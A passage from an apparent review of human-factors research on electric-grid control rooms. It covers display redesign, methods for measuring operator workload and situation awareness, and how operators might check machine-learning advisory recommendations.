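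The solution depends on a mental model that nobody mentions until step 82 of the exercise. A high-voltage line that carries little or no power supplies reactive power, like a capacitor, and raises the voltage at whichever end is connected. The line between Homer and Moses is connected only at Homer, where the voltage is already too high. The operators agree to open it at Homer and close it at Moses, which should lower the voltage at Homer and raise it at Moses.

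This exercise suggests that displays should highlight the conflict when a breaker is marked closed on a line with no flow. When a line is connected at only one end, they should also show which end and how much reactive power the line supplies there. Anderson and colleagues give a typical figure of 0.19 megavars (the unit of reactive power) per kilometer for a 230-kilovolt overhead line, so a 100-kilometer line would add about 19 megavars to the substation it is connected to. An operator who saw such a figure at Homer might think of moving that reactive power elsewhere in fewer than 82 steps.

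Greitzer and Podmore also went through the conversation and listed every noun, and every action with its object. They found 72 nouns and 55 actions, which they propose as a checklist of what a competent operator should understand. The list needs sorting before it can be used to choose what displays show, because it includes "another six hours" alongside "breaker" and "line capacitance".

The exercise shows that the model can describe an operator's reasoning in useful detail, but it does not show that real operators reason this way. Industry experts wrote the script, so the delay until step 82 was partly their choice, and Greitzer and Podmore say that more scenarios are needed to tell whether theirs is typical. The model also rests on work with other professions, much of it on people who could see the fire they were dealing with. Grid operators see only what somebody has put on a screen, so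 their ability to recognize a situation depends more on how the display is designed.

### Where a computed study takes over

Anderson and colleagues extended the model to reflect that grid operators can often calculate the result of an action, which firefighters have to imagine. In their account, operators notice cues, form an explanation, and check it with both mental simulation and software such as real-time contingency analysis (RTCA).

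Experienced operators usually know the direction of an effect without a computer, for instance that a line will carry less if generation falls at the sending end and rises at the receiving end. They also have rules of thumb for recognizing danger. Under one rule, a network may be approaching voltage collapse when it sends 500 megawatts over 500 miles of 500-kilovolt line, 300 megawatts over 300 miles at 345 kilovolts, or 200 megawatts over 200 miles at 230 kilovolts. Anderson and colleagues recommend these rules only for quick assessment, not in place of a full study.

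Software is better than operators at calculating the size of an effect and at checking many cases. An operator can mentally simulate the loss of line 2, but not 9,000 contingencies in turn. For most of them, RTCA replaces the operator's mental simulation rather than checking it, and the operator first learns of a problem from its list of harmful contingencies. The display then has to help the operator work backwards from a result such as "this line would reach 134.8%" to the outage and the flows that explain it.

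During a storm in Ohio in June 2022, operators had to make a decision that required more calculation than adding up percentages in their heads. Winds of 80 to 90 miles per hour put dozens of lines and substations out of service during record heat. Anderson and colleagues recount that the transmission operator and the reliability coordinator studied the simultaneous loss of five pieces of equipment and, based on that study, disconnected 500 megawatts of customer demand before any further failure occurred. The transmission operator reported how much demand it could disconnect at each substation, and the coordinator identified where this would best relieve the overloads. They also talked continuously by telephone, comparing equipment ratings and network layouts before they acted.

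Software helps less with the last step, testing the plan. RTCA runs its standard list on the network as it is now, not as it would be after the operator's proposed action. To test an action, an operator or engineer typically saves a snapshot of the network, loads it into a separate study program and makes the change there. Greitzer and Podmore observe that operators often have no time for such studies. Instead, they adjust the network a little at a time and watch the result, or ask a colleague. An advisory that could test a proposed action within seconds would meet this need and fit the way operators already work.

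### Redesigning a display for the loss of one element

*Overview Report* (Greitzer, 2011) describes the most detailed public attempt among these studies to design displays around operators' decisions. In 2009 and 2010, a PNNL team analyzed and redesigned displays for a utility in the northwestern United States, where operators are called dispatchers.

To choose a problem, the team first grouped the candidates into four. Seven dispatchers each divided ten votes among seven criteria to weight them, then helped to rate the groups against those criteria. An overview of normal operations scored 100% of the possible points, outages affecting transmission paths (groups of lines that together carry power between two areas) 94%, restoration after a blackout 83% and alarm displays 46%. The team chose outages because it doubted that it could finish the overview in the first phase, and narrowed the task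 to the loss of one element, such as a line, on one path.

The dispatchers cared most about displays that several people share. None of them used a vote on whether other utilities had the same problem. That is reasonable when the aim is to improve one's own control room, but it means another utility should repeat the exercise rather than just copy the screen.

The loss of one element could set off more than a dozen alarms, each with its own written instructions. The team drew these instructions as flowcharts showing the order of the tasks and whom to call. The instructions did not fully show what information dispatchers used to judge what was wrong and how to fix it. To find out, the team prepared questions about every alarm and interviewed experienced dispatchers individually and in groups. Because of shift schedules, the team sometimes had to arrange interviews a month ahead.

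One alarm meant that the flow on a path had exceeded its operating transfer capability, the most the path can safely carry under present conditions. Outages and other conditions reduce this limit, and dispatchers call these reductions "deductions". The team listed nine pieces of information a dispatcher needed to deal with the alarm and looked for each on the existing screens.

| Information needed | Where the dispatcher could find it |
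|---|---|
| Transfer limit | On the alarm summary screen |
| Actual and scheduled limit | On the display in use |
| Amount over the limit | Not available |
| Deductions that lower the limit | On another screen, after scrolling |
| Reasons for the deductions | Not available |
| Choices of action | Not available |
| Effect of each action | Not available |
| Actual time in violation | Not available |
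| System frequency | Only on the wall display |

Only one of the nine items was on the display in use; three were elsewhere and five were missing. (Greitzer also describes the transfer limit as part of an alarm message on the main display, so the count there may be two.) The missing items matter more than the scattered ones. A dispatcher can learn where to find the frequency, and the effort of moving between screens can be measured and reduced, but practice won't reveal the effect of an action if the system never calculates it.

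The violation time was missing because the display's timer started only when a dispatcher began to enter new values, not when the alarm arrived. Dispatchers first had to study the situation and choose a course of action, which they said usually took about 40 to 50% of the whole violation time.

Suppose dispatchers had 20 minutes to clear a violation and spent the first 8 to 10 studying it. The timer would start from zero only then, with 10 to 12 minutes left. A dispatcher who trusted it would think the full 20 minutes remained and might call for a generator that needs 15 minutes to start, which would be ready 3 to 5 minutes too late. The 20-minute limit is invented, but the timer would overstate the remaining time under any limit.

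The 40 to 50% figure is the dispatchers' own estimate, and nobody appears to have timed them. It includes both the time they spent looking for numbers and the time they spent thinking about them. A better layout mainly reduces the time spent looking, so it would be wrong to expect a new screen to save half of the violation time.

The old screen had other problems. It put all its text in capitals and used nine colors, some with several meanings. Cyan marked the violation timers, which were urgent, but also the least important messages in the alarm list. Green covered much of the screen because the software's manual reserved it for values that dispatchers could change, so the display looked reassuring even during an alarm. Information that dispatchers seldom needed took up the top left, where people start reading. Dispatchers had to telephone each plant to find out which generators were ready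 to start. They also had to run some values through a calculator on another screen and copy the results back by hand.

The new screen puts the most important paths at the top, each with a bar showing its actual flow, scheduled flow and limit, so dispatchers can see the margin without subtracting. The most restrictive deduction appears beside the bar, and a click brings up the rest. The screen also shows the violation time, the frequency and the reactive reserves. It lists how many generators are running, how many could start within 10 minutes and how many would need up to an hour. The main screen shows only the plants that the dispatchers control, and a pop-up window shows the others.

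Most of these changes follow directly from the interviews. The choice of colors is more debatable. The new screen still uses seven, so its main advantage is that each color has one meaning. Green now means normal and red means that the dispatcher must act. But on many circuit diagrams, as Greitzer acknowledges, green marks an open, dead circuit and red a live one. A dispatcher who moves between the two kinds of screen has to reverse the meanings, so it would be safer to mark urgency with a shape as well. The new design does this for alarms, using a triangular warning icon.

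The utility installed prototypes of the main screen and two supporting screens in its control center and training center for dispatchers to try during a breaking-in period. The public version of the report, abridged from about 180 pages, gives no measured gain in performance and no comparison of how quickly or accurately dispatchers cleared a violation with the old and new screens. It recommends a cost-benefit analysis, so the benefits had probably not yet been established. The project is good evidence of how to find what a display lacks, but it only weakly supports claims about how much operators gain when the missing information is added.

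### Faults that hide information in plain sight

Operators can miss information even when it is on the right screen. Endsley names several design faults that cause this. Misplaced salience means something unimportant stands out more than something important, like the green background that made an alarming screen look calm. Data overload means information arrives faster than a person can take it in. Attentional narrowing means concentrating on one thing and losing track of the rest.

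Gooris and colleagues observed all three in a study at Texas A&M University. Three people with power-system experience stood in for operators and ran a simulated network of 42 substations and similar connection points. In the scenario, a tornado disconnected three lines, and the participants had to prevent a blackout while cutting off as few customers as possible. They thought aloud as they worked, and wore an eye tracker in the second of two sessions.

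To change a generator's output, participants opened a window and typed a new target. The window also showed the generator's maximum and minimum output, but less prominently. Participants looked at the area around the target about 38 times, for 16.8 seconds in all, and at the limits about 12 times, for 3.6 seconds. They often asked for more power than the generator could supply, and no additional power came.

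The viewing times are weaker evidence than they seem, because people naturally look longer at a box they have to type in, and the same difference would appear in a well-designed window. The impossible requests are better evidence. They show that participants acted without using information right in front of them. The data also cannot separate misplaced salience from attentional narrowing, since Gooris and colleagues infer both from the same neglect of the limits. They suggest that the misplaced salience probably caused the narrowing.

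Gooris and colleagues' evidence for data overload comes from participants' comments, mainly that the simulation moved too fast and that they felt short of time. Participants sometimes stopped to collect their thoughts. They also tended to repeat one kind of action, such as disconnecting customers, when changing a generator's output might have worked. The researchers attribute this to faulty mental models, a fourth problem on Endsley's list. The pilot had only three participants and no alternative display for comparison, so it can identify possible faults but not show how common they are.

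It does suggest simple fixes. The window could show the limits in larger text or warn the user when a target exceeds them. Gooris and colleagues also propose replacing the typed number with a percentage of the generator's range and buttons to raise or lower it. That seems the best of the three, because a control that stops at 100% prevents the user from setting a target above the limit, while a warning gives a busy operator another message to dismiss.

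It is useful to check more elaborate graphics for the same three faults. A one-line diagram draws each circuit as a single line and can show its loading as a number or a small pie chart. A color contour shades a map by voltage, as a weather map does by temperature, so that a weak area appears as a patch. Animated arrows show the direction of flow. A contour should help an operator find a weak area, but it cannot show exactly how far one substation is below its limit. Moving arrows attract the eye whether or not the flow matters, and if every line has them, the line that needs attention may be harder to see.

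A utility choosing among these graphics should therefore measure how quickly operators find the problem separately from how quickly they correct it, because a graphic could easily speed up the first and slow down the second. It should also count wrong actions, since a quick response at the wrong substation doesn't correct the problem. EPRI offers a training program on good display practice and a set of standardized operator dashboards, which could at least save each utility from having to devise its own color scheme.

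### What an ML advisory would have to show

The dispatchers in the PNNL project asked for computed advice. They wanted the screen to show whether they could schedule power in the opposite direction to offset a flow, whether there was room to circulate power, and whether they should curtail scheduled transfers. They also wanted an estimate of how much to curtail and how far below the limit that would bring them. Greitzer reports that the new design included a button for alarms and mitigation strategies, but the team did not prototype the display for them and left further work on it for later.

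The dispatchers who made these requests knew which calculation they lacked and wanted a computer to do it, which does not fit the common picture of operators as hostile to new tools. Anderson and colleagues expect operators to leave a tool unused if its logic, or the way it presents results, does not support how they make decisions. They admit that published evidence on how operators use such tools is scarce, so this is informed judgment, though both the interviews and the decision model support it.

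The dispatchers asked for all the options, but this seems to conflict with the model, in which experts consider one action at a time. They probably wanted to know which of a few familiar actions were possible at that moment, since this depends on schedules and spare capacity that nobody can remember. A short list of familiar actions, each with its effect, would serve that purpose. Twenty combinations ranked by a score would be unsuitable, because the operator would have to work out what each one did before imagining the result. The tool should also calculate the effect of any action the operator proposes.

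The operator needs to see how far each action brings the flow below the limit, how long it takes compared with the time actually left, and whether it makes another contingency worse. NERC's *SA for System Operators* similarly says that recommendations for corrective action should account for possible harm to the grid, and that operators should be able to carry out the action quickly with the resources they have. An advisory that recommends starting a generator without giving its start-up time has the same fault as the old violation timer.

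Operators also need to be able to check the advice against what they already know. In the Seattle–Renton corridor example, power is flowing toward Renton and the two remaining lines are at 70%. If an advisory recommends more generation near Renton and less near Seattle, and shows that both lines would fall to 50%, the operator can add the two figures and see that if one line then tripped, the other would be at about 100%. If 93% of the tripped line's flow moves to the other, as calculated earlier, the loading would be about 96%, so the advice is plausible, though the margin is thin.

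If the advisory instead gave 60% on each line as low enough, the same sum would give 120%, and the calculated loading would still be about 116%. An operator could reject that advice in seconds. But an advisory containing only "raise generation at Renton by 200 megawatts" would give the operator no percentages to add, so even a large error could go unnoticed.

This kind of check works only when the operator's mental models are accurate. With five pieces of equipment out of service, as in the Ohio study, few people could estimate the right answer closely enough to notice a wrong one. In such cases, an ordinary power-flow calculation should test the recommended action before the operator sees it, and the screen should show the result alongside the advice.

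Checking an advisory against a calculation won't reveal an error if both use the same wrong data. In the restoration exercise, an advisory based on the closed breaker symbol would have recommended more reactive power from Locher, and a power-flow program using the same breaker position would have given the same result. PNNL's interviews about the 2003 blackout revealed several reasons why operators look for corroboration of what they are told about the grid. An advisory can help them find it by listing the few measurements its recommendation depends on and marking any that conflict. In the exercise, it would have shown the breaker reported as closed next to an unchanged line flow, and the operator would have known to send someone to check.

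## Measuring operator workload

Sorting out conflicting measurements takes time and attention, and an operator may have little of either during a storm. A utility should therefore find out how busy its operators already are before it gives them another tool to check. Researchers can't measure workload directly, so they infer it from operators' own reports, how well operators handle an extra task, their physical responses and control-room logs. These measures often give different results.

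### Asking the operators

The best-known questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which NASA's Ames Research Center developed in the 1980s. Operators rate six items from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. On the performance scale, a high number means the work went badly. For each of the 15 possible pairs of items, operators then choose the one that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they choose an item is its weight in the overall score. Many researchers skip the weighting and average the six ratings.

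The two methods can rank the same tools differently. Suppose an operator handles one simulated storm with the present screens and an equally severe one with a new tool, and gives these invented ratings:

| Item | Weight | Present screens | New tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5 | 80 | 70 |
| Physical demand | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Time pressure | 5 | 90 | 70 |
| Performance (high is bad) | 2 | 40 | 60 |
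| Effort | 2 | 70 | 70 |
| Frustration | 1 | 50 | 80 |
| **Weighted score** | | **74.7** | **69.3** |
| **Unweighted mean** | | **56.7** | **61.7** |

The weighted score for the present screens is (5 × 80 + 0 × 10 + 5 × 90 + 2 × 40 + 2 × 70 + 1 × 50) ÷ 15, or 74.7. The unweighted mean is only 56.7, because it gives the light physical work the same weight as the severe time pressure. The new tool reduces workload by 5.3 points on the weighted score but increases it by 5 points on the unweighted mean.

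The operator in this example divided 15 points freely. Comparing pairs could not produce two weights of 5, because the operator would have to choose between mental demand and time pressure. With weights of 4 for mental demand and 2 for frustration, the scores would be 72.7 and 70.0, so the new tool would still score better, but by only half as much.

A utility should choose its scoring method before the trial so that a supporter of the tool can't pick the more favorable score afterwards. It should also use the same weights for both tools, so that nobody mistakes a change in weights for a change in workload. The six separate ratings are often more useful than either total. Here they show that the tool relieved time pressure but left the operator more frustrated and less satisfied with the work, which the designers can investigate.

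Dickinson, Byblow and Ryan (1993), in *Order effects and the weighting process in workload assessment*, had power-grid operators do their normal tasks under simulated quiet and busy conditions. NASA-TLX scores differed significantly between the two, so the questionnaire can at least distinguish a busy desk from a quiet one. Weighted and unweighted scores correlated highly but not perfectly. That correlation is weak evidence that both scoring methods would favour the same tool in a comparison, because the operators also differed widely in how much workload they perceived. If some operators give high ratings throughout and others low ones, the two sets of scores can correlate well even when they rank the tools differently. The differences between operators are also a reason to have every operator try both tools, instead of giving each tool to a separate group.

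Ratings also depend on memory. An operator who spends one hour of an eight-hour shift at a workload of 90 and the other seven at 40 averages about 46, so a questionnaire at the end of the shift may show moderate workload. Asking for a rating during the high-workload hour would add to the load. In a simulator, the trainer can pause the scenario to ask.

### Extra tasks, heartbeats and logs

A secondary task shows how much attention the main work leaves over. For example, researchers may ask operators in a simulator to press a button whenever they hear a tone. If the responses slow down, the main work has probably become more demanding. The result depends on the secondary task, because two visual tasks interfere with each other more than a visual task and a listening task do. Operators could therefore still respond quickly to a tone when a cluttered screen has added to their workload. Such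 a task is not appropriate in a live control room, but the time operators take to answer routine telephone calls is a reasonable substitute.

Physiological measures don't require the operator to do anything extra. Heart-rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats, is one of the more practical ones and usually falls as load rises. Afzal, Prouzeau and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms*, chose it for a study of Australian operators because scalp electrodes would have been more intrusive and more sensitive to movement. But heart-rate variability also changes with fear, walking and conversation, and it does not always change with load. In *HRV-Based Multimodal Physiological Signal Monitoring Using Wearable Biosensors in Human–Computer Interaction*, strategy-game players reported more load when they had to multitask, but their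 heart-rate variability as a group did not change significantly. It matched perceived load more closely within individual players than across the group, so researchers should compare each operator with their own baseline.

In an experiment by Derrick and Wickens, the conclusion about workload depended on which of three measures was used. Participants did two tasks at once, and performed better when the tasks were different than when they were identical. They rated both combinations as equally difficult, but their heart measures indicated a higher workload when the tasks were different.

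Logs of calls, alarms and switching are easy to collect and cover every shift. Suppose that in one hour an operator takes 12 two-minute calls, handles 20 alarms at 30 seconds each and carries out two five-minute switching orders. This totals 44 minutes, or 73% of the hour, which is under the 80% limit mentioned earlier for plant operators. The true figure could be lower, because the operator may have read some alarms during the calls. It could also be higher, because the operator may have spent the other 16 minutes working out why a voltage was falling, which the logs would not show.

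### What studies of grid operators have found

Few researchers have measured the workload of grid operators, and most of their samples are small. In *Multifactorial Measurement of Mental Strain for Developing Adaptive Assistance Systems*, Rey-Becerra, Hartwig and Wischniewski (2025) studied 20 dispatchers at a German energy company, 19 of them from its electricity division, over 23 normal shifts with no critical incidents. After each shift, the dispatchers rated how much attention different kinds of mental work had taken. The averages were about 60 out of 100 for language, speech, vision and central thinking, and 36 for spatial reasoning. The researchers call this a moderate load, but the standard deviations were all 30 points or more, so that description fits the average better than it fits individual dispatchers.

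Afzal and colleagues studied operators in training scenarios and live operation, and observed some unexpected events. These events raised the operators' workload, partly because of how the control room worked. Each operator had seven screens, arranged to suit normal conditions. When something went wrong, operators looked back and forth between distant screens and searched for the right procedure among hundreds of Word documents. They also had to keep telling colleagues what they were doing, because the system didn't show it. Better software could reduce all of this work. However, the study was exploratory and these burdens increased together, so it cannot show which one a utility should fix first.

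In northeastern Brazil, 32 control-center operators completed NASA-TLX questionnaires for *Aspects of cognitive neuroergonomics and human factors*. Melo, Silva and colleagues (2013), in *Ergonomics Aspects in Operators of the Electric Power Control and Operation Centers*, recommend the same questionnaire as part of a wider method, but report no ratings. These studies offer no agreed score above which a grid operator is overloaded, so a utility will learn more by comparing ratings from its own busy and quiet shifts.

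### The work of finding the right screen

Part of an operator's workload comes from the software rather than the network. Human-factors researchers call the work of opening, arranging and searching displays "interface management". The most thorough study of it is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Interface Management Tasks on Crew Performance and Safety* (2002), which draws on a literature review, interviews with specialists from many industries, scenario walkthroughs at seven process-control facilities and two simulator studies.

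Research has found that interface management can harm performance in two ways. Navigating between displays takes attention away from the main task. And when operators are busy, they stop navigating and work without information they may need. To check whether a transformer can carry more power, a grid operator may have to leave the network diagram, find the substation and open another page. During that time, the operator is not watching the diagram. An operator who decides the search isn't worth the time has to act without knowing the transformer's limit.

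Operators often used the displays already in front of them instead of calling up better ones. They tended to keep every display in a fixed place, although designers had expected them to rearrange their flexible workstations for each situation. Where a control room also had old panels with fixed instruments, operators frequently went back to those in difficult situations. They were reluctant to navigate between displays even when workload was low, sometimes because they did not know where information was or how to set up a display. More training could help, as could extra monitors and displays that combine everything a task needs. Operators can come to like a display that looks crowded at first.

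Very few experiments had examined the question directly, so these conclusions rest on many partial sources that agree. A panel of experts in the study also thought it likely that interface management could affect safety, but they were assessing a hypothetical plant modification. The same reluctance may explain some of the calls that grid operators made to their neighbors during the 2003 blackout, since Guttromson and colleagues found that displays could have supplied most of the information the operators asked for.

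These findings make low activity hard to interpret. An operator who opens few displays may be having an easy shift or may be too busy to look. In a simulator, a utility can distinguish the two by listing the displays a scenario requires and counting how many the operator opened.

### Why quiet shifts are a problem too

Operators also need vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. Rey-Becerra, Tegtmeier and colleagues interviewed six dispatchers for *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention* (2026). The dispatchers said that quiet periods were monotonous and their attention dropped, and that sudden changes from calm to high pressure were especially exhausting.

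When nothing has happened for hours, every look at the display confirms what the operator already expects. Looking again seems pointless, so attention drifts. Monotony can also tire people who have done very little, a condition called passive fatigue. If a line then trips, the operator has to start working at full speed, perhaps without having noticed how the flows changed over the past hour.

Normal shifts do not necessarily have this effect. The 20 German dispatchers reported about as much energy after their shifts (3.4 on a five-point scale) as before (3.5). But their load was moderate rather than low, none of the shifts was at night, and questionnaires before and after a shift cannot detect a dip in energy during it.

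NASA-TLX is not much help in measuring vigilance, because a low score, such as 20, could come from a comfortable operator or from one who has stopped watching. A better test is a long, quiet simulation in which one voltage drifts slowly toward its limit during the first hour and another during the third. If operators take much longer to notice the second drift, their vigilance has declined.

### Whether advice reduces workload

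Automation may make quiet periods more common. Svensson (2025), in *Being in Control*, used interviews and questionnaires to study how control-room work is changing, mainly at the companies that run transmission networks. Less predictable power flows have given operators more to do and less time to monitor, but the participants expected automation to make the work more passive again. For example, Nordic operators have activated certain power reserves mainly by telephone, and software is taking over that job. A call log would then show less work, but would miss the effort of understanding what the software is doing, which Svensson expects to become part of the job.

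An ML advisory similarly removes some analysis and adds some checking. Suppose an operator deals with 12 problems an hour and needs 4 minutes to analyze each, or 48 minutes in all. With an advisory, the operator spends 1 minute reading the advice on each problem and 2 minutes checking it, which reduces the total to 36 minutes. An operator who doesn't check the advice spends only 12 minutes, so any measure of workload would show the largest benefit for that operator.

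Managers may then decide that the operator has time for more work. If they add half of another desk's work, the operator has 18 problems an hour and needs 54 minutes to analyse them, more than before the tool was introduced. If the tool fails, each hour's problems take 72 minutes to analyse. These numbers are invented, but Rey-Becerra and colleagues do suggest giving the German dispatchers more variety or responsibility because they were not overwhelmed. This might relieve boredom, but measurements from shifts without a critical incident cannot show whether the dispatchers would have time for the extra work in an emergency.

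Average workload also doesn't show when a tool saves time. Advice on a familiar problem is quick to check, so a tool may save the most time on quiet days, when operators would benefit from having more to do. In a storm, advice on unusual combinations of outages takes longer to check. So a tool could reduce average workload while making quiet shifts duller and busy ones harder.

According to the 2026 German study, there is no known standard method for evaluating the assistance systems that dispatchers use, so a utility has to design its own trial. The same operators should work through matched quiet and busy scenarios, with and without the tool. Observers should time analysis, reading and checking separately, and record the six NASA-TLX ratings, the delay in answering routine calls and any problems the operators miss. The tool has reduced workload if ratings fall and operators answer calls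 faster while still checking the advice and missing no more problems than they do without it. If ratings fall because operators have almost stopped checking the advice, they have become complacent.

Operators should take part in workload studies as a crew, since they may spend much of the time that machine-learning advice saves explaining it to each other. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* describes PNNL's trial of a machine-learning recommender, in which researchers studied individual participants instead of full teams because of Covid restrictions.

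A trial before installation cannot show what managers will do with the time saved, so the utility should keep a record afterward of how many tasks and desks each operator covers. Whenever either number rises, it should repeat the busy scenario with the tool switched off. In the example above, this test would reveal the overload of 72 minutes of work per hour before a real failure occurred.

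## Measuring situation awareness

An operator can have a light workload and still be wrong about the network. After line 3 between Seattle and Renton trips, an operator who wrongly believes that the other two lines have spare capacity may feel comfortable. If no second line trips, the shift will end without an overload whether or not the operator understood the corridor, so the mistake can't be detected from the outcome. A utility that wants to know what its operators understand has to measure that separately from workload and outcomes.

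In *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023) compared the available methods for readers who test military systems. They want a measure to be reliable (it gives similar results when repeated), sensitive (it can tell high awareness from low) and valid (it captures awareness and not something related, such as workload). The methods that measure awareness most directly also interrupt operators the most.

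### Freezing the simulation

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988, normally needs a simulator. The trainer stops the scenario at a moment operators cannot predict, blanks their screens and asks questions about the network, then compares the answers with what the simulator recorded. The questions come from a goal-directed task analysis, so they cover what operators need for their decisions. For the Seattle–Renton trip, a trainer could ask these:

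| Level | Question | Correct answer | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which line in the corridor is out of service? | Line 3 | Line 3 |
| Perception | How heavily is line 1 loaded? | 70% | 65 to 75% |
| Understanding | Could the corridor lose another line without an overload? | No | No |
| Projection | How heavily would line 1 be loaded if line 2 tripped now? | 134.8% | 125 to 145% |

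The accepted ranges are a matter of judgment, but the trainer should set them before the exercise. An operator who adds the two loadings and answers 140% has understood the danger and deserves the point. *Operators' cognitive performance under extreme hot-humid exposure and its physiological-psychological mechanism* (2024), an experiment on nuclear plant operation, avoided false precision by asking participants for the approximate range of readings such as pressure and temperature. It also asked them to identify the accident and locate the fault, and a grid trainer could use those two questions almost unchanged.

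The score is the percentage of correct answers, preferably reported separately for each level. Suppose an operator answers six questions at each of three pauses and gets 12 of the 18 right, or 67%. With so few questions, the 95% margin of error is about 22 percentage points, so one scenario cannot separate a good operator from a mediocre one. Ten operators would give 180 answers and a margin of about 7 points. The true margin would be somewhat larger because one person's answers tend to be correlated. SAGAT is therefore better for comparing two displays across a group than for grading individuals.

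Green and colleagues report that meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) found that SAGAT is reliable and that its scores predict performance. The main objection is that SAGAT partly tests memory, because the screens are blank while operators answer. An operator who can normally see a voltage on the wallboard has no reason to memorize it, but loses a point for not remembering it. Trainers can limit this problem by asking about things operators should have in mind anyway, such as whether the corridor can survive another failure, rather than how many megawatts it carries.

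Stopping the scenario also changes it. An operator who has just answered a question about losing line 2 will probably check line 2 when the simulation restarts. Trainers can vary the questions and run some scenarios without pauses to see whether operators perform differently. *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (2026) used two pauses in a simulated nuclear accident. The 41 participants, 33 of them licensed operators, worked in teams of two or three. Two pauses disturb a crew very little, but a lapse that began and ended between them would go undetected.

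Connors, Endsley and Jones published a study of transmission and distribution companies in 2007, and Lenox, Connors and Endsley followed it in 2011 with a baseline evaluation of situation awareness among power-system operation supervisors. Gooris and colleagues credit this line of work with establishing a baseline for operators' awareness, and say that many of the studies froze a simulation to ask questions. They do not repeat the scores. One utility's scores could not serve as a pass mark for another, because the questions differ with the network and the scenario, so 70% in one control room may represent better awareness than 80% in another. A utility needs to measure its own baseline with its present screens before it changes anything.

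### Asking while the simulation runs

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the screens on while operators answer questions. Operators get a signal that a question is waiting, and they accept it when they have a moment. The score is the time they take to answer correctly, usually counted from when they accept.

In a grid simulator, the trainer could telephone as a neighboring utility and ask, "If you lost line 2 now, would line 1 overload?" One operator says yes after 3 seconds. Another opens the contingency-analysis window and says yes after 15 seconds. Both are right, but only the first already had the danger in mind. SPAM still gives the second some credit for knowing where to look, which seems fair because no operator can memorize thousands of readings. The method suits people who think situation awareness is not all in the mind. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment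 Approaches in Aviation Environments* (2018) cites an article on that question, *Is situation awareness all in the mind?*

Green and colleagues report that SPAM predicts performance about as well as SAGAT does. It interrupts less, but an operator in an alarm flood may leave the question waiting for ten minutes, so data are missing just when awareness is most at risk. Trainers should record the waiting time, since a long wait is itself a sign of high workload. They should also report wrong answers separately, because otherwise an operator who quickly gets four of ten questions right could appear more aware than a slower colleague who gets nine right.

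### Asking operators to rate themselves

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is the most popular questionnaire. After the exercise, operators answer ten general questions, such as how likely the situation was to change suddenly, how much attention they had to spare and how familiar the situation was. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) gives the scoring formula:

SART = U − (D − S)

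U is understanding, the sum of ratings for the quantity of information, its quality and the operator's familiarity with the situation. D is the demand on attention, the sum of ratings for instability, complexity and variability. S is the supply of attention, the sum of ratings for alertness, concentration, division of attention and spare capacity. If operators rate each item from 1 to 7, the total can range from −14 to 46.

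Only three of the ten ratings concern understanding, so a tool can improve the score without improving operators' understanding. In an invented example, an operator in a simulated storm rates understanding at 15, demand at 18 and supply at 16. The score is 15 − (18 − 16), or 13. With an ML advisory, demand falls to 9, supply rises to 20 and understanding stays at 15, so the score doubles to 26. Even if understanding fell to 10, the score would be 21. A vendor could honestly report such a result as improved situation awareness.

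The research supports this worry. Green and colleagues cite frequent criticism that SART largely measures workload, and a 2020 meta-analysis by Endsley in which SART did not predict scores on objective questions. Endsley invented the competing method, so she had an interest in the outcome, but a meta-analysis by Bakdash and colleagues also found only a weak link between SART and overall performance. Another self-rating questionnaire, the Mission Awareness Rating Scale, asked soldiers to rate their own perception, understanding and projection, and it did not predict how well their missions went.

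A more basic problem with self-ratings is that operators cannot report what they do not know they missed. Someone who never noticed that line 3 had tripped may sincerely report an excellent understanding of the network. SART is nonetheless easy to administer, does not interrupt the exercise, and is more useful alongside SAGAT. An operator who rates their understanding highly but gets half the SAGAT questions wrong is a particular risk, because they have no reason to look again.

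### Ratings by trainers

A trainer can measure situation awareness by asking operators open questions and judging the answers. PNNL did this with operators from four utilities, in studies that Fallon presented in April 2026. During simulator training, the trainer periodically asked what had changed in the network, to test perception. The trainer then asked the operators to describe its present state, with the critical problems in order of priority, to test understanding.

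In the sample question for projection, the trainer asked the operators how they expected the arming levels of a remedial action scheme to change as the day went on. This equipment automatically disconnects generators or customers after certain failures, and engineers arm it for more or less power as conditions change. The trainer rated the answers from 1 (incomplete situation awareness) to 5 (complete).

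An open question can reveal reasoning that a percentage doesn't show, but the score depends on the trainer. One trainer may give a 4 for naming the two most urgent of three problems, while another gives a 2 for missing the third. Trainers who have spent two days teaching a crew may also want to see improvement. A utility should write down the points that a complete answer must contain, and have two people rate recordings independently without knowing which display or training the crew had.

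Endsley's three levels did not cover everything these operators said. PNNL's researchers sorted the rest into three themes: operating limits ("We don't like our 230 to go above 241 kV"), strategies, and factors that might change those strategies. One operator planned to stabilize the network by disconnecting customers, then bring up generation. Another could restore an area alone but expected to do it faster with a line from Bonneville, a neighboring transmission operator.

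This finding does not contradict Endsley's model, in which decisions follow from awareness and actions follow from decisions, but it does mean that a trainer who rates only the three levels will miss much of the job. An operator who knows that the voltage is 240 kilovolts and rising could earn a 5 without knowing how to lower it. Adding the question "What will you do, and what could stop it from working?" would fill the gap. The answer should have its own score, because a poor strategy and a poor grasp of the network need different training.

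PNNL will also assess critical thinking in the 12-hour training course that Fallon describes as current work. The course includes simulator exercises before, during and after the lessons. Assessors will check whether operators identified all the relevant information, drew the correct conclusion and could name the assumptions behind it. Naming assumptions would have been valuable in the restoration exercise described earlier, where everybody assumed that a breaker was closed because its symbol showed it closed.

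An earlier PNNL study shows how difficult it is to draw conclusions from ratings. Greitzer, Dauenhauer and colleagues (2009), in *Experimental Evaluation of Electric Power Grid Visualization Tools in the EIOC*, tested two display tools on seven power-system professionals. One tool showed contingencies graphically and the other helped identify bad measurements. In each of two experiments, some participants had the tool and the others did not. Two reviewers from utilities watched the screen recordings, read the debriefing transcripts and rated the operators' performance.

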